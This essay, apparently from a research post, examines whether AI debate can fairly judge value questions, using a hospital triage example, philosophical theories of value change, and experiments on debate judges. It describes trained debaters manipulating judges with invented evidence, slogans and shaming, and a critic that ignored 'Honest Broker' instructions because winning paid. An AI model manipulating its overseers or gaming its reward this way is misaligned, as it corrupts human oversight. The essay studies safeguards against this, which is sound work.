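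The test suits debate well because a transcript records much of what influenced the judge. A researcher could point out that one debater repeated the same sentence in every speech without arguing for it, and ask the judge whether she would have resisted the repetition if she had noticed it at the time. But she would answer with the values she has after the debate, so if the repetition changed them, she may say that she would have welcomed it.

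In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman acknowledged two other problems. Irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done in a hypothetical situation. People can also like a result while disliking how they got it, as when someone loves playing the piano but hates her teacher's methods. A judge could likewise resent a debater for shaming her and still think her old concern was exaggerated.

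He later revised the test so that a value is the judge's own only if she would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how it arose. Weimer objected that the brainwashed twin is still a problem because her present mental structure determines how she would respond, and thorough brainwashers would make sure that she felt comfortable with brainwashing.

A good history may not be enough either. In an example of Mele's that Weimer discusses, an addiction researcher named Alice deliberately addicts herself to heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the craving. Although she acquired the desire autonomously, she no longer has it autonomously. Mele therefore suggested that she must also be able to shed the desire if she rationally judges that she should.

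Researchers could partly check this by giving a judge a good reason to return to her old weights and seeing whether she can respond to it. They would learn more from this than from asking whether she is glad she changed. But anyone who never concludes that she ought to shed the value also meets Mele's condition, and a completely converted judge would never conclude that.

### What would a better-informed judge want?

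In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described how people can test their moral views against each other. They start with the judgments they are most confident in, leaving out those they made while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain from the answer. They look for principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, and they continue until the principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

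On this account, the judge should treat a value she acquired in a debate like any other. She should keep it if it fits with her other judgments once she has considered the alternatives, and give it up if it doesn't. This test is more demanding than Frankfurt's, because wanting to keep the value isn't enough. Debate could help her apply it, since an opponent can supply judgments she had failed to consider.

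A judge may be able to reach more than one reflective equilibrium. If she starts with a strong conviction about equality, she might adjust her principles to protect it. After a debate, she might instead adjust them to protect her new conviction about lives. Rawls asked whether reflective equilibrium is unique and left the question open.

In 1986, Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. He imagined a traveler named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

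The distinction between the two selves is useful in the triage case. A fully informed judge who never tires might not need to worry much about equal treatment as a separate value, because she would notice every patient whom the system underrated. But she would know that the actual judge tends to forget patients with thin records, and she might want her to give equality extra weight as a precaution. So we shouldn't assume that the ideal judge's own weights are the ones the actual judge ought to have. (Railton's example concerns what is good for a person, so applying it to a judge's moral values stretches it.)

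### Where does idealization lead?

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. But he doubts that idealization leads to a single set of values. People who learn the same facts in a different order may end up with different values. For example, if the judge read a heart surgeon's memoir and a history of segregated hospitals, the book she read first could affect what she noticed in the other.

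Giving the judge more facts may not determine which changes of value she would endorse. If the facts we have now don't settle how much equality matters compared with saving lives, it is hard to see why a complete set would. So we also have to specify how the ideal judge reflects, and Carlsmith found problems with each way of choosing a method. We could use the method the actual judge prefers, but she may have no settled preference, or she may be wrong about which method to trust. If we use the method her ideal self would prefer, we need to know who her ideal self is before we can find the method, which Carlsmith compared to choosing a voting procedure by holding a vote under the best procedure.

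A judge's approval of a change in their values is weak evidence for the change if the same method produced both. Carlsmith pointed out that someone who can brainwash you into wanting only paperclips can probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Carlsmith himself offers the best reply, which is that the different ideal selves may still agree about a good deal. This could help with triage. Suppose ten versions of the judge reflect carefully after reading the same books in different orders. They all give families' say a weight of 0.2, but the weight they give to equal treatment ranges from 0.25 to 0.45, and saving lives gets the rest. The system's score then ranges from +0.105 to −0.115, so reflection doesn't settle whether she should accept it. But none of the ten gives equal treatment a weight as low as 0.1, and none gives priority to people who pay the most tax. If a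 debate led her to either of those positions, all ten would object.

On reflection, a judge might therefore rule out some changes without being able to rank the rest. This is enough to condemn a debate that makes a judge callous, but not to decide whether to give equality a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

Carlsmith also thinks that a person needn't obey an ideal self even if all the methods converge on one. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the parts of him that led to it. If Carlsmith is right, there is sometimes no fact about what the judge would endorse for researchers to discover, and she has to decide for herself.

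### Values she can't yet understand

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argued that we can't properly evaluate some experiences without having had them. Her opening example is whether to become a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will want different things. Your friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

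Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists religious and ideological conversion as possible cases. If a debate changed a judge this deeply, she could not assess the change by imagining it beforehand or by relying on her later approval. Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience to find out who they will become, but a judge who agreed to hear a debate about triage has hardly made that choice.

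Few debates would be so dramatic, and several philosophers doubt that even the standard examples are beyond imagining. Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone evidence of what being a parent is like. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. If they are right, the judge could learn a lot about what it is like to wait for hours as a patient whom the system has ranked low, and then decide whether this should change her values.

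Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who deliberately work toward a value they don't yet have. A student might take a music class because she hopes to love music that still bores her. Her present values don't fully justify this, and she doesn't yet have the new one. Callard thinks the student can still act rationally on "proleptic reasons," which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good."

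A judge could do something similar. When the cleaner's daughter objects that no person ever decided her mother could wait, the judge may suspect that this matters in a way she doesn't yet understand, and question both debaters until she understands it. If she comes to care about it, she will have brought about much of the change herself. Callard's account offers less support for a value the judge acquires without trying.

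A vague sense that there is something worth learning can also mislead people. Someone might join a cult because its members seem to understand something that others don't. We can see what is wrong in that case only by looking at what the cult does next.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI and changing values, does look at this. She argues that a change of value can be legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it came about, whether or not the new value is a good one. Three of her characters all end up loving jazz:

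- **Daniel** dozes off at a concert but has an inkling that he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts and gradually comes to love the music. He could have stopped at any point.
- **Elsa** joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
- **Finley** has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed.

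Most people would say that Daniel's change is fine and Elsa's isn't, even though both acquired the same value. Ammann thinks the difference lies in how far each of them directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She considers Finley's case ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for a new interest, the company had its own reasons for choosing the videos, and systems like the company's can encourage compulsive use.

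A debate judge resembles Finley in that she doesn't choose the arguments, and training has selected them for their power to win. But she knows that the debaters want to persuade her, and one of them is arguing against the change. By Ammann's standard, it would also matter whether she could interrupt, ask to hear more about a value both sides had neglected, or postpone her verdict.

This account partly escapes the circularity, because we don't have to ask the judge whether she likes her new values to find out whether she was able to pause the debate. But people use their freedom to stop only if they still see a reason to. Finley could have closed the app on any evening. A judge who has begun to feel ashamed of her concern for poor patients may not want more time, even if she is free to ask for it.

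Ammann presents the account as a starting point. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some changes may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate, and she wants to test her view against parenting and education. Her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the people affected could back out. She accepts that she would miss some good changes this way, and prefers that to giving up the standard.

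### The wrong of preventing moral learning

Ammann argues that preventing legitimate value change can also be wrong, which gives developers a reason not to respond to these worries by protecting judges from any change. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from exploring new values would restrict an important freedom. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that because people have often been wrong about what matters, they should preserve their ability to change their minds.

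This ability can decline even if nobody forbids anything. Ammann draws on C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit measures of a value narrow people's attention. When a school relies on grade averages, students and teachers may stop noticing qualities the averages don't capture, such as curiosity or wisdom, and so fail to see what is missing. Scoring debates by weights that the judge reported in advance could have a similar effect. A judge who listed three values might look for arguments about those three and never discover that she also cares about a fair span of life.

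In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modeled a population in which each person has an AI assistant that estimates their values from a running average of what they valued in the past. The more strongly the assistant is aligned with that estimate, the more it pulls the person back toward it. When social conditions change, a strong and inflexible pull can keep the whole population from adapting. The model assumes that each set of conditions has a best set of values, so people who don't adapt are worse off by assumption. It doesn't show that real assistants have this effect, but it does show how aligning an assistant with a person's past values can influence the values they hold later.

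The stakes also depend on how wrong people's present values are. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post for the research organization Forethought, argues that AI systems entrusted with major decisions should sometimes revise their values in response to moral arguments. It warns that AI could otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, and that moral errors will matter far more as technology becomes more powerful. The argument also applies to the people whose verdicts train AI systems, because the systems will inherit their mistakes if these judges can't learn. But the post also argues that an AI's desires should change only for good reasons, and we would still need a way to recognize those reasons.

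### A formula for endorsement

Kanwal and Tran expressed their limit on later regret, which they call reflective endorsement, as a formula. They write τ for the whole course of an interaction, including the person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences at every step, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. A function D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied those final preferences would make the person with what happened. It is high if the person would rather have had some readily available alternative. The system may follow a policy only if

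D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

A judge whose values have changed completely doesn't regret the change, so her D_refl is zero and the system passes. The formula therefore doesn't solve the central problem. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require her approval over a period rather than at a single moment. This would help only with changes that fade.

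Kanwal and Tran combine this limit with several others, so it is fairer to ask whether the whole set avoids the problem. One of the others requires that the person's factual errors not be expected to grow. That would rule out an invented trial, but they say explicitly that it doesn't cover moral disagreement, so a debater could still shame the judge out of a value.

Their limit on total influence is more promising, because it doesn't use the judge's final preferences to decide whether a change is acceptable. It compares her preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as reading a neutral summary of the case. Suppose the baseline leaves her weights at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and we measure influence by adding up how far each weight has moved from there. A debater who moves her to 0.7 for lives and 0.1 for equality has shifted her by 0.6. With a limit of 0.3, the designers could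 forbid this even if she was delighted with the result.

But a debater who moves the judge's weights to 0.5 and 0.3 by repeating a slogan has shifted them by only 0.2, which the limit allows and which is enough to reverse her verdict. If an honest argument convinces her to give a fair span of life a weight of 0.2, her old weights shrink to make room for it, and the total shift is 0.4. The limit would forbid this shift even though an honest argument caused it, because it measures only how far her weights move.

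Kanwal and Tran don't claim to have solved the problem. They say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination or addiction. They also concede that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements once a model includes changing preferences.

### Four changes in the triage case

The theories are easier to compare when applied to specific changes of value. In each case, the judge first rejects the triage system and later accepts it.

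**She corrects an inconsistency.** Last year she supported merging two small emergency rooms into a large one because it would save lives, even though poor patients would have to travel further. A debater asks why she gives equality so much more weight in triage. She can't find a relevant difference between the two cases, so she changes her weights to 0.5 for lives, 0.3 for equality and 0.2 for families' say.

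**She understands a new perspective.** Relatives of people who died while waiting describe the years that followed. She realizes she had been treating these deaths as entries in a table and arrives at the same new weights. She applies them equally to patients whose families she hasn't heard from.

**Repetition shifts a weight.** One debater says in every speech that saving lives matters most but never argues for it. The judge again ends up with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

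**The judge adopts a value while exhausted.** At the end of the judge's sixth debate of the day, a debater tells her that everyone is entitled to a fair span of life. She is too tired to think of an objection and gives this value a weight of 0.2.

| Account | Inconsistency | New perspective | Repetition | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers if she wants it to move her | Hers if she wants it to move her | Hers if she wants it to move her | Hers if she wants it to move her |
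| Rawls | Keep it if it fits her other judgments | Keep it if it fits her other judgments | Drop it unless her other judgments support it | Reconsider it when rested |
| Railton | Keep it if a better-informed judge would resolve the conflict this way | Probably keep it, since she is better informed | Probably drop it, since she has learned nothing | Depends on what an alert, informed judge would want for her |
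| Christman's 1991 test | Passes | Passes | Fails if she would have resisted on noticing | Fails if tiredness explains why she didn't resist |
| Callard | Aspiration only if she was seeking a better view | Aspiration if she was trying to understand | Not aspiration | Not aspiration |
| Ammann | Legitimate if she did the reasoning | Legitimate if she could question it or stop | Doubtful | Doubtful |

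The first three changes produce identical weights, so a theory based only on the weights can't distinguish them. Frankfurt's test also depends on what the judge wants to be moved by, but its verdict is still the same for all three if she is equally content with each result. On the other accounts, she has more reason to trust the corrected inconsistency and the new perspective than the slogan, because in those two cases she can point to something that supports her new weights.

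Even the judge who corrected an inconsistency might not endorse the change on reflection, because she could also have made her views consistent by deciding that merging the emergency rooms was a mistake. If the debater presented only one way to resolve the inconsistency and she didn't notice the other, she has done only part of the reasoning. Rawls would want her to consider both, and Railton's better-informed judge would know about both.

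The relatives' testimony needs a similar check. It taught her about deaths in waiting rooms, but she has heard nothing comparable from poor patients who waited longer than they should have. If hearing from those patients would move her back to 0.4 and 0.4, her new weights reflect whose perspective she happened to hear. On most of these accounts, she should hear from the patients before she trusts the change.

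The theories that take the judge's circumstances into account agree most closely about fatigue. Rawls excluded judgments made in poor conditions, Christman didn't count a lack of resistance if it was caused by something that inhibits self-reflection, and a judge who can barely follow the argument has little ability to change course in Ammann's sense. None of this counts against the value itself. If she hears the case for a fair span of life again the next morning, along with the objections she was too tired to think of, and still finds it convincing, she can adopt the value then.

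## Can the rules of debate or the choice of judges prevent either failure?

Designers could adopt several debate rules besides letting a tired judge hear an argument again the next morning. Most of these would protect the judge from one failure but leave her open to the other. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from questions with known answers.

### An opponent who exposes the move

The opponent is a safeguard built into every debate. In principle, it can expose attempts to change the judge's values as well as attempts to exploit them. If a debater lists five hospitals where deaths fell, the opponent can name the three where they didn't. It can also point out that a slogan has come up in every speech without a supporting reason, or warn the judge that a claim about appeals is attractive mainly to families like hers.

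Experiments show that an opposing debater helps judges answer factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people on ten developments in science and technology that few of them knew much about. Judges answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again, while a comparison group questioned a single consultant. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 68 judges with strong convictions, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptics.

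| Questions | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The debate group in the science study started further behind, which left it more room to improve. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views also gave up a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Skeptics ended up at 69.0% after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

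An opponent can help during training too. Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics model against a critic, and it reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained without one. A model rewarded by an answer checker reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers cared more that the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Without it, the judge's verdicts matched the right answers less and less well as training went on. That stability would matter even more for questions of value, where developers have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

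Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. But the critic was rewarded for defeating the other side, so it learned to attack just as a critic with adversarial instructions did. A rule against manipulating a judge's values would probably fail in the same way unless debaters were penalized for breaking it. The result also suggests that a trained opponent will accuse the other side of manipulation whether or not the accusation is true, so the judge would have to check each one herself.

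Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical changes moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, even when both sides spoke. On a question of value, the opponent can either expose a slogan or answer with one of its own, and it will expose the slogan only if doing so wins more often. Two equally strong slogans may cancel out, as competing frames often do, but the judge would then have heard no reasons for either side.

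### Writing the weights down before the debate

A judge who writes down her weights in advance can compare her verdict with them. The best evidence that this can help comes from research on hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assign male and female applicants to jobs associated with one sex. The participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, even though they didn't think the men and women had different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when people committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

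The triage judge could make a similar mistake without a debater's help. Suppose she starts with weights of about 0.44 for lives, 0.44 for equal treatment and 0.11 for families' say. She then learns that relatives can appeal and that educated families like hers win most of the appeals, and she comes to think families' say matters more than she thought. The system scores −0.01 at her original weights, but +0.02 if she raises families' say to 0.2. Holding her to the weights she wrote down would keep her from adjusting her principles to suit her family.

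But the safeguard works only if the bias hasn't already affected the weights. If she had written down 0.2 at the start partly because she wanted families like hers to get their way, recording the number would preserve the bias and make it look like a principle. Letting the written weights decide the verdict would stop debaters from winning by changing her values. But like any scoring by her earlier values, it would block honest moral arguments as well as slogans, and debaters could still win by inventing a trial as easily as before.

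Designers could leave room for moral learning by using the written weights only to flag verdicts for review. If the judge's verdict depends on weights well outside her usual range, a reviewer would ask which argument moved her and examine it. But this gives the reviewer a good deal of influence, and it would miss small shifts that decide close cases.

Designers would also have to decide whether debaters may see the weights. The models that Carro and colleagues tested rarely departed from their own opinions unless they had a description of the judge, and o3 was much better at steering people when it could see what they valued. Both results favor hiding the weights from debaters. In the COVID-19 study, however, AI judges with assigned personalities were right about as often when the debaters knew their personalities (78.5%) as when they didn't (77.3%). Those debaters were arguing about facts,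 though, and both sides had the same information about the judge.

Sealing the weights may lead a debater to waste its speeches on things the judge doesn't care about. It also hides only how she differs from other judges, because a debater trained on thousands of verdicts will have learned what most judges respond to without seeing anyone's weights.

### Separate judges for facts and values

A hospital could divide the work between two groups. One would hear the debate about what the triage system does and supply the estimates. The other would hear a debate about how much lives, equality and families' say should count, and supply the weights. Someone would then multiply the estimates by the weights.

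This makes it harder to pass off one kind of argument as the other. The people who estimate the nurses' performance don't set the weights, so the story of the father who died in the waiting room could no longer raise the weight on saving lives while seeming to be evidence about the nurses. The factual questions are also judged in the setting where the existing evidence that debate works applies best.

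A debater can still mislead the fact judges by citing an invented trial, and the value judges by repeating a slogan. The value judges may be easier to sway because they have no facts to test the arguments against. In a debate about whether life matters more than equality, with no patients or numbers to consider, a judge has little to base her decision on except how the speeches make her feel.

It is also hard to state a weight without knowing what is at stake. In the triage formula, a rating of +1 means that an option serves a value completely. A weight of 0.4 on saving lives may seem low if +1 stands for preventing twelve deaths a year, and high if it stands for preventing one. The value judges could therefore learn that the choice involves up to twelve deaths and up to an hour's extra wait, and decide how they would trade one against the other, before anyone tells them which option has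 which effect. The hiring study used the same order.

Definitions cause more trouble because somebody has to decide whether "equal treatment" means equal waits or a common rule. The score is −0.06 on one reading and +0.10 on the debater's mixed reading. If the fact judges decide, they are settling a question of value without saying so. A debater who loses the argument about weights could then win by persuading them to adopt a favorable definition. The value judges should settle the meaning first, but they may not notice that a word is ambiguous until they see a case where its meanings lead to different results.

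Some facts also change what a person should value. The judge who wanted relatives to have a say because she thought they caught doctors' mistakes would drop the concern if she learned that they almost never do. If the two groups of judges never speak, the value judges will keep giving weight to concerns that rest on false beliefs. The groups could share their findings and vote again, but each exchange gives debaters another chance to mix questions of fact with questions of value.

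### A second verdict after a delay

Asking the judge to vote again two weeks later, while considering all her values, protects her from appeals that work only while they are fresh. If a vivid story had made her overlook equal treatment, she would probably remember that value by then. The delay also gives somebody time to check whether a trial cited in the debate exists. Without that check, a second vote does little about false claims, since a judge who believed in an invented trial may still believe in it two weeks later.

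Lasting changes of value would get through. Two weeks after people in Hong Kong talked to a chatbot for five minutes, their moral ratings had mostly held, although it is unclear how much of that was due to the chatbot.

Asking judges again after a delay could make the problem worse if designers train on the later verdict. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a vivid image persuades 60 of 100 judges on the day, but only 40 of them still agree two weeks later. Shaming judges for being sentimental about the poor persuades 50, and 48 still agree. Training would favor the image if it used the first verdict and shaming if it used the second. The delay filters out brief distractions and rewards whatever changes judges most lastingly, which could be a good argument or deep damage to their values.

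Training also requires far too many verdicts for people to give each one twice. A developer might instead audit a random sample of debates by collecting second verdicts later. If a style of argument won often in the first verdicts but lost its advantage in the second, the developer could stop rewarding it.

The AI judge that Kenton and colleagues used was frozen, meaning that training never updated it, so it began every debate in the same state. A debater can't permanently change the values of such a judge, so trying to do so gains it nothing in later debates. The debater can still change how the judge weighs its values during a debate, and the reward depends only on that.

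### Which judges, and how many?

Frozen AI judges would be an attractive safeguard if they judged well, but results so far are mixed. In the 2026 experiments on science and technology, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so these models had less to learn from a debate than people did.

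Among human judges, voting gave the best results. When small groups decided by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated both results by regrouping data they had already collected. Group deliberation did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward.

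A panel would stop a debater from winning by fitting its case to a single judge. The surgeon who gives lives a weight of 0.6 would accept the triage system, but the original judge and the civil rights lawyer would reject it. A debater who wanted all three votes would need arguments that work on people with different priorities. This gives some protection against debaters exploiting one judge's prejudice, or changing a judge's values in a way that depends on that judge's history.

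It offers much less protection against appeals that work on nearly everyone. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the formula for how much voting can help. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is

(1/*K*) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

If one judge errs 10% of the time, the variance of the error is 0.09. Averaging three such judges reduces it to 0.03 if they err independently, but only to 0.078 if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The best AI judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, and the best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If everyone on a triage panel finds a death in a waiting room more vivid than a long average wait, adding members will make the panel more expensive without making it harder to sway.

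Weighting votes by confidence also calls for care. It made sense for facts because more confident judges were more often right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. Nobody knows whether people who are surer of their values have better ones, and the most confident judge might be one who thinks that the biggest taxpayers should go first. If the surgeon votes for the system with a confidence of 95 and the other two vote against it with 45 and 40, the surgeon outvotes them by 95 to 85.

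Discussion can push judges to conform to the majority, at least when the judges are AIs. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time during deliberation, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Judges who held the right answer alone gave it up more often than judges who held the wrong one alone. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation, while panels of seven copies did not improve. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the researchers couldn't tell which kind of diversity helped. Adding members to a panel made no reliable difference.

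On a question of value, a lone dissenter may be the only judge who has understood the cleaner's daughter, or the only one a debater has misled. Pressure to agree removes both kinds of dissent. Having judges vote separately preserves both and lets a researcher ask the dissenter for reasons.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The results suggest that the roles and rules given to models affect how agreeable and how confident they are, so whoever sets them may influence a panel's moral verdicts without expressing a view on any of them. Whoever picks the panel's members has even more influence. A panel of two surgeons and a lawyer would accept the triage system, but replacing one surgeon with a second lawyer would lead the panel to reject it, even though nobody on either panel had made a mistake.

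### Guided reflection

The safeguards described so far rely on the judge's own report of her values. Another approach is to help her work out what she values. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a chatbot to do this and tried it with 30 people. Of these, 21 decided whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully toward its neighbors, and nine decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone.

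The chatbot showed each person a varied set of examples and asked for a judgment and a reason. It then guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others and asked whether they mattered. After that, it asked about the example for which its prediction of the person's judgment was least certain. A language model given the whole conversation predicted the person's later judgments 9–12% more accurately than one given only the person's feedback on examples.

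A guide like this could prompt the triage judge to consider whether she would care as much about families' say if poor families won most of the appeals. If she noticed that she wouldn't, she could remove the part of that concern she disowns before any debater could use it. The guide could also mention a fair span of life, so that she wouldn't mistake an old concern for a new one when a debater raised it, but it wouldn't help against an invented trial.

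The guide might also change her values. Blair and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences partly through reflection, so a chatbot that suggests which features to consider helps construct them. Their participants judged the test cases after talking to the chatbot, so any new priorities it gave them would have shaped those judgments too. A model given the conversation would then have predicted the judgments better. We therefore can't tell from the improvement in accuracy whether the chatbot uncovered people's values or supplied them.

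In a debate, the guide would be a consultant without an opponent. Even assistants told not to promote any value have briefly shifted people's priorities. Designers could reduce the danger by holding the guide's conversation with the judge before she learns what the debate is about, and by never basing the guide's reward on the verdict. They could also replace the guide with a fixed list of questions. A list can't respond to her answers, but nobody can tune it to her during the conversation, and outsiders can read it beforehand and object to slanted questions.

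### What carries over to questions of value

A researcher who repeated the human experiments with the driving charge could not fill in the table's "correct" columns, but some of the findings should still apply. Part of any dispute about values is factual, and if debate helps people decide what masks do, it may help them decide how many poor households drive to work. On questions of fact, researchers have observed shared errors, pressure to conform and debaters who ignore instructions that lower their reward. These problems are also likely to occur in debates about values.

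The central result doesn't carry over to questions of value. Debate moved people away from false beliefs, and the researchers could call this an improvement because they knew which beliefs were false. If a debate moved just as many people away from their earlier view of equality, the same numbers could result from moral progress or successful manipulation. The hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute doesn't help either, since "lives matter more than equality" isn't a lie. Kenton and colleagues warned that value judgments "may behave differently" from mathematics, because an AI judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

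An alternative to measuring a verdict's accuracy is to test how well it stands up to questions. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine AI models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. An AI judge identified the type of argument each model had used, such as an analogy or an appeal to consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. Two AI judges then scored whether the model's claims were reasonable to believe, were relevant to the conclusion and together gave enough reason to accept it. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defense had failed.

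This method is useful for studying changes of value because Henselmans and colleagues recorded whether a model changed its position under questioning but left this out of the quality score, since a new consideration can be a good reason to change. They also found that, on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model they could check defended its verdict with a different type of argument from the one it had used in its reasoning. People may do this too. The triage judge could defend her vote by appealing to families' rights when her real reason was her own family's advantage.

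But a judge can defend a bad value well. The judge who favors the biggest taxpayers could answer every critical question calmly. And if a skilled debater has just changed a judge's opinion, she can repeat the debater's excellent defense of the new one.

### What an equivalent test would measure

Researchers could get closer to an answer key by planting arguments whose merit they already know. They don't know whether the hospital should adopt the triage system, but they would know that they had invented a trial or offered a slogan without a reason. They could also plant an argument that should succeed, such as one showing judges that a patient's name influenced them even though they firmly believe names shouldn't matter. Each judge would hear one planted argument in an otherwise identical debate, and the researchers would count how many verdicts each argument reversed compared with a debate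 without it.

The table uses made-up numbers to show why they would need all three.

| Safeguard | Reversed by an invented trial | Reversed by a slogan | Reversed by exposing a disowned bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Written weights decide the verdict | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Second verdict after two weeks | 37 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Opponent free to reply | 12 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

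If the researchers planted only slogans, they would conclude that written weights were a perfect safeguard. They would see from the other columns that judges still believed false claims and had stopped learning.

They would also want to know what caused each reversal. To find out, they would need to measure judges' beliefs and weights separately and test whether the changes transfer to new cases. The science study included a factual version of such a transfer test. After reading a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a judge might answer a question about a crash in 2000. Judges got 58.4% of these related questions right, compared with 50.6% of the original questions before the debate, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. A test of values would need more people, because a change of weight may be small and will show up only in close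 cases.

Trained debaters should then replace the scripted speeches, since a safeguard that stops a researcher's slogan may not stop one that a debater has learned over thousands of rounds of training. The researchers would have to label the debaters' moves afterward and would disagree about some of them. Most would call an invented trial a fault, but they might never agree on how much the relatives of people who died waiting should be able to sway a judge.
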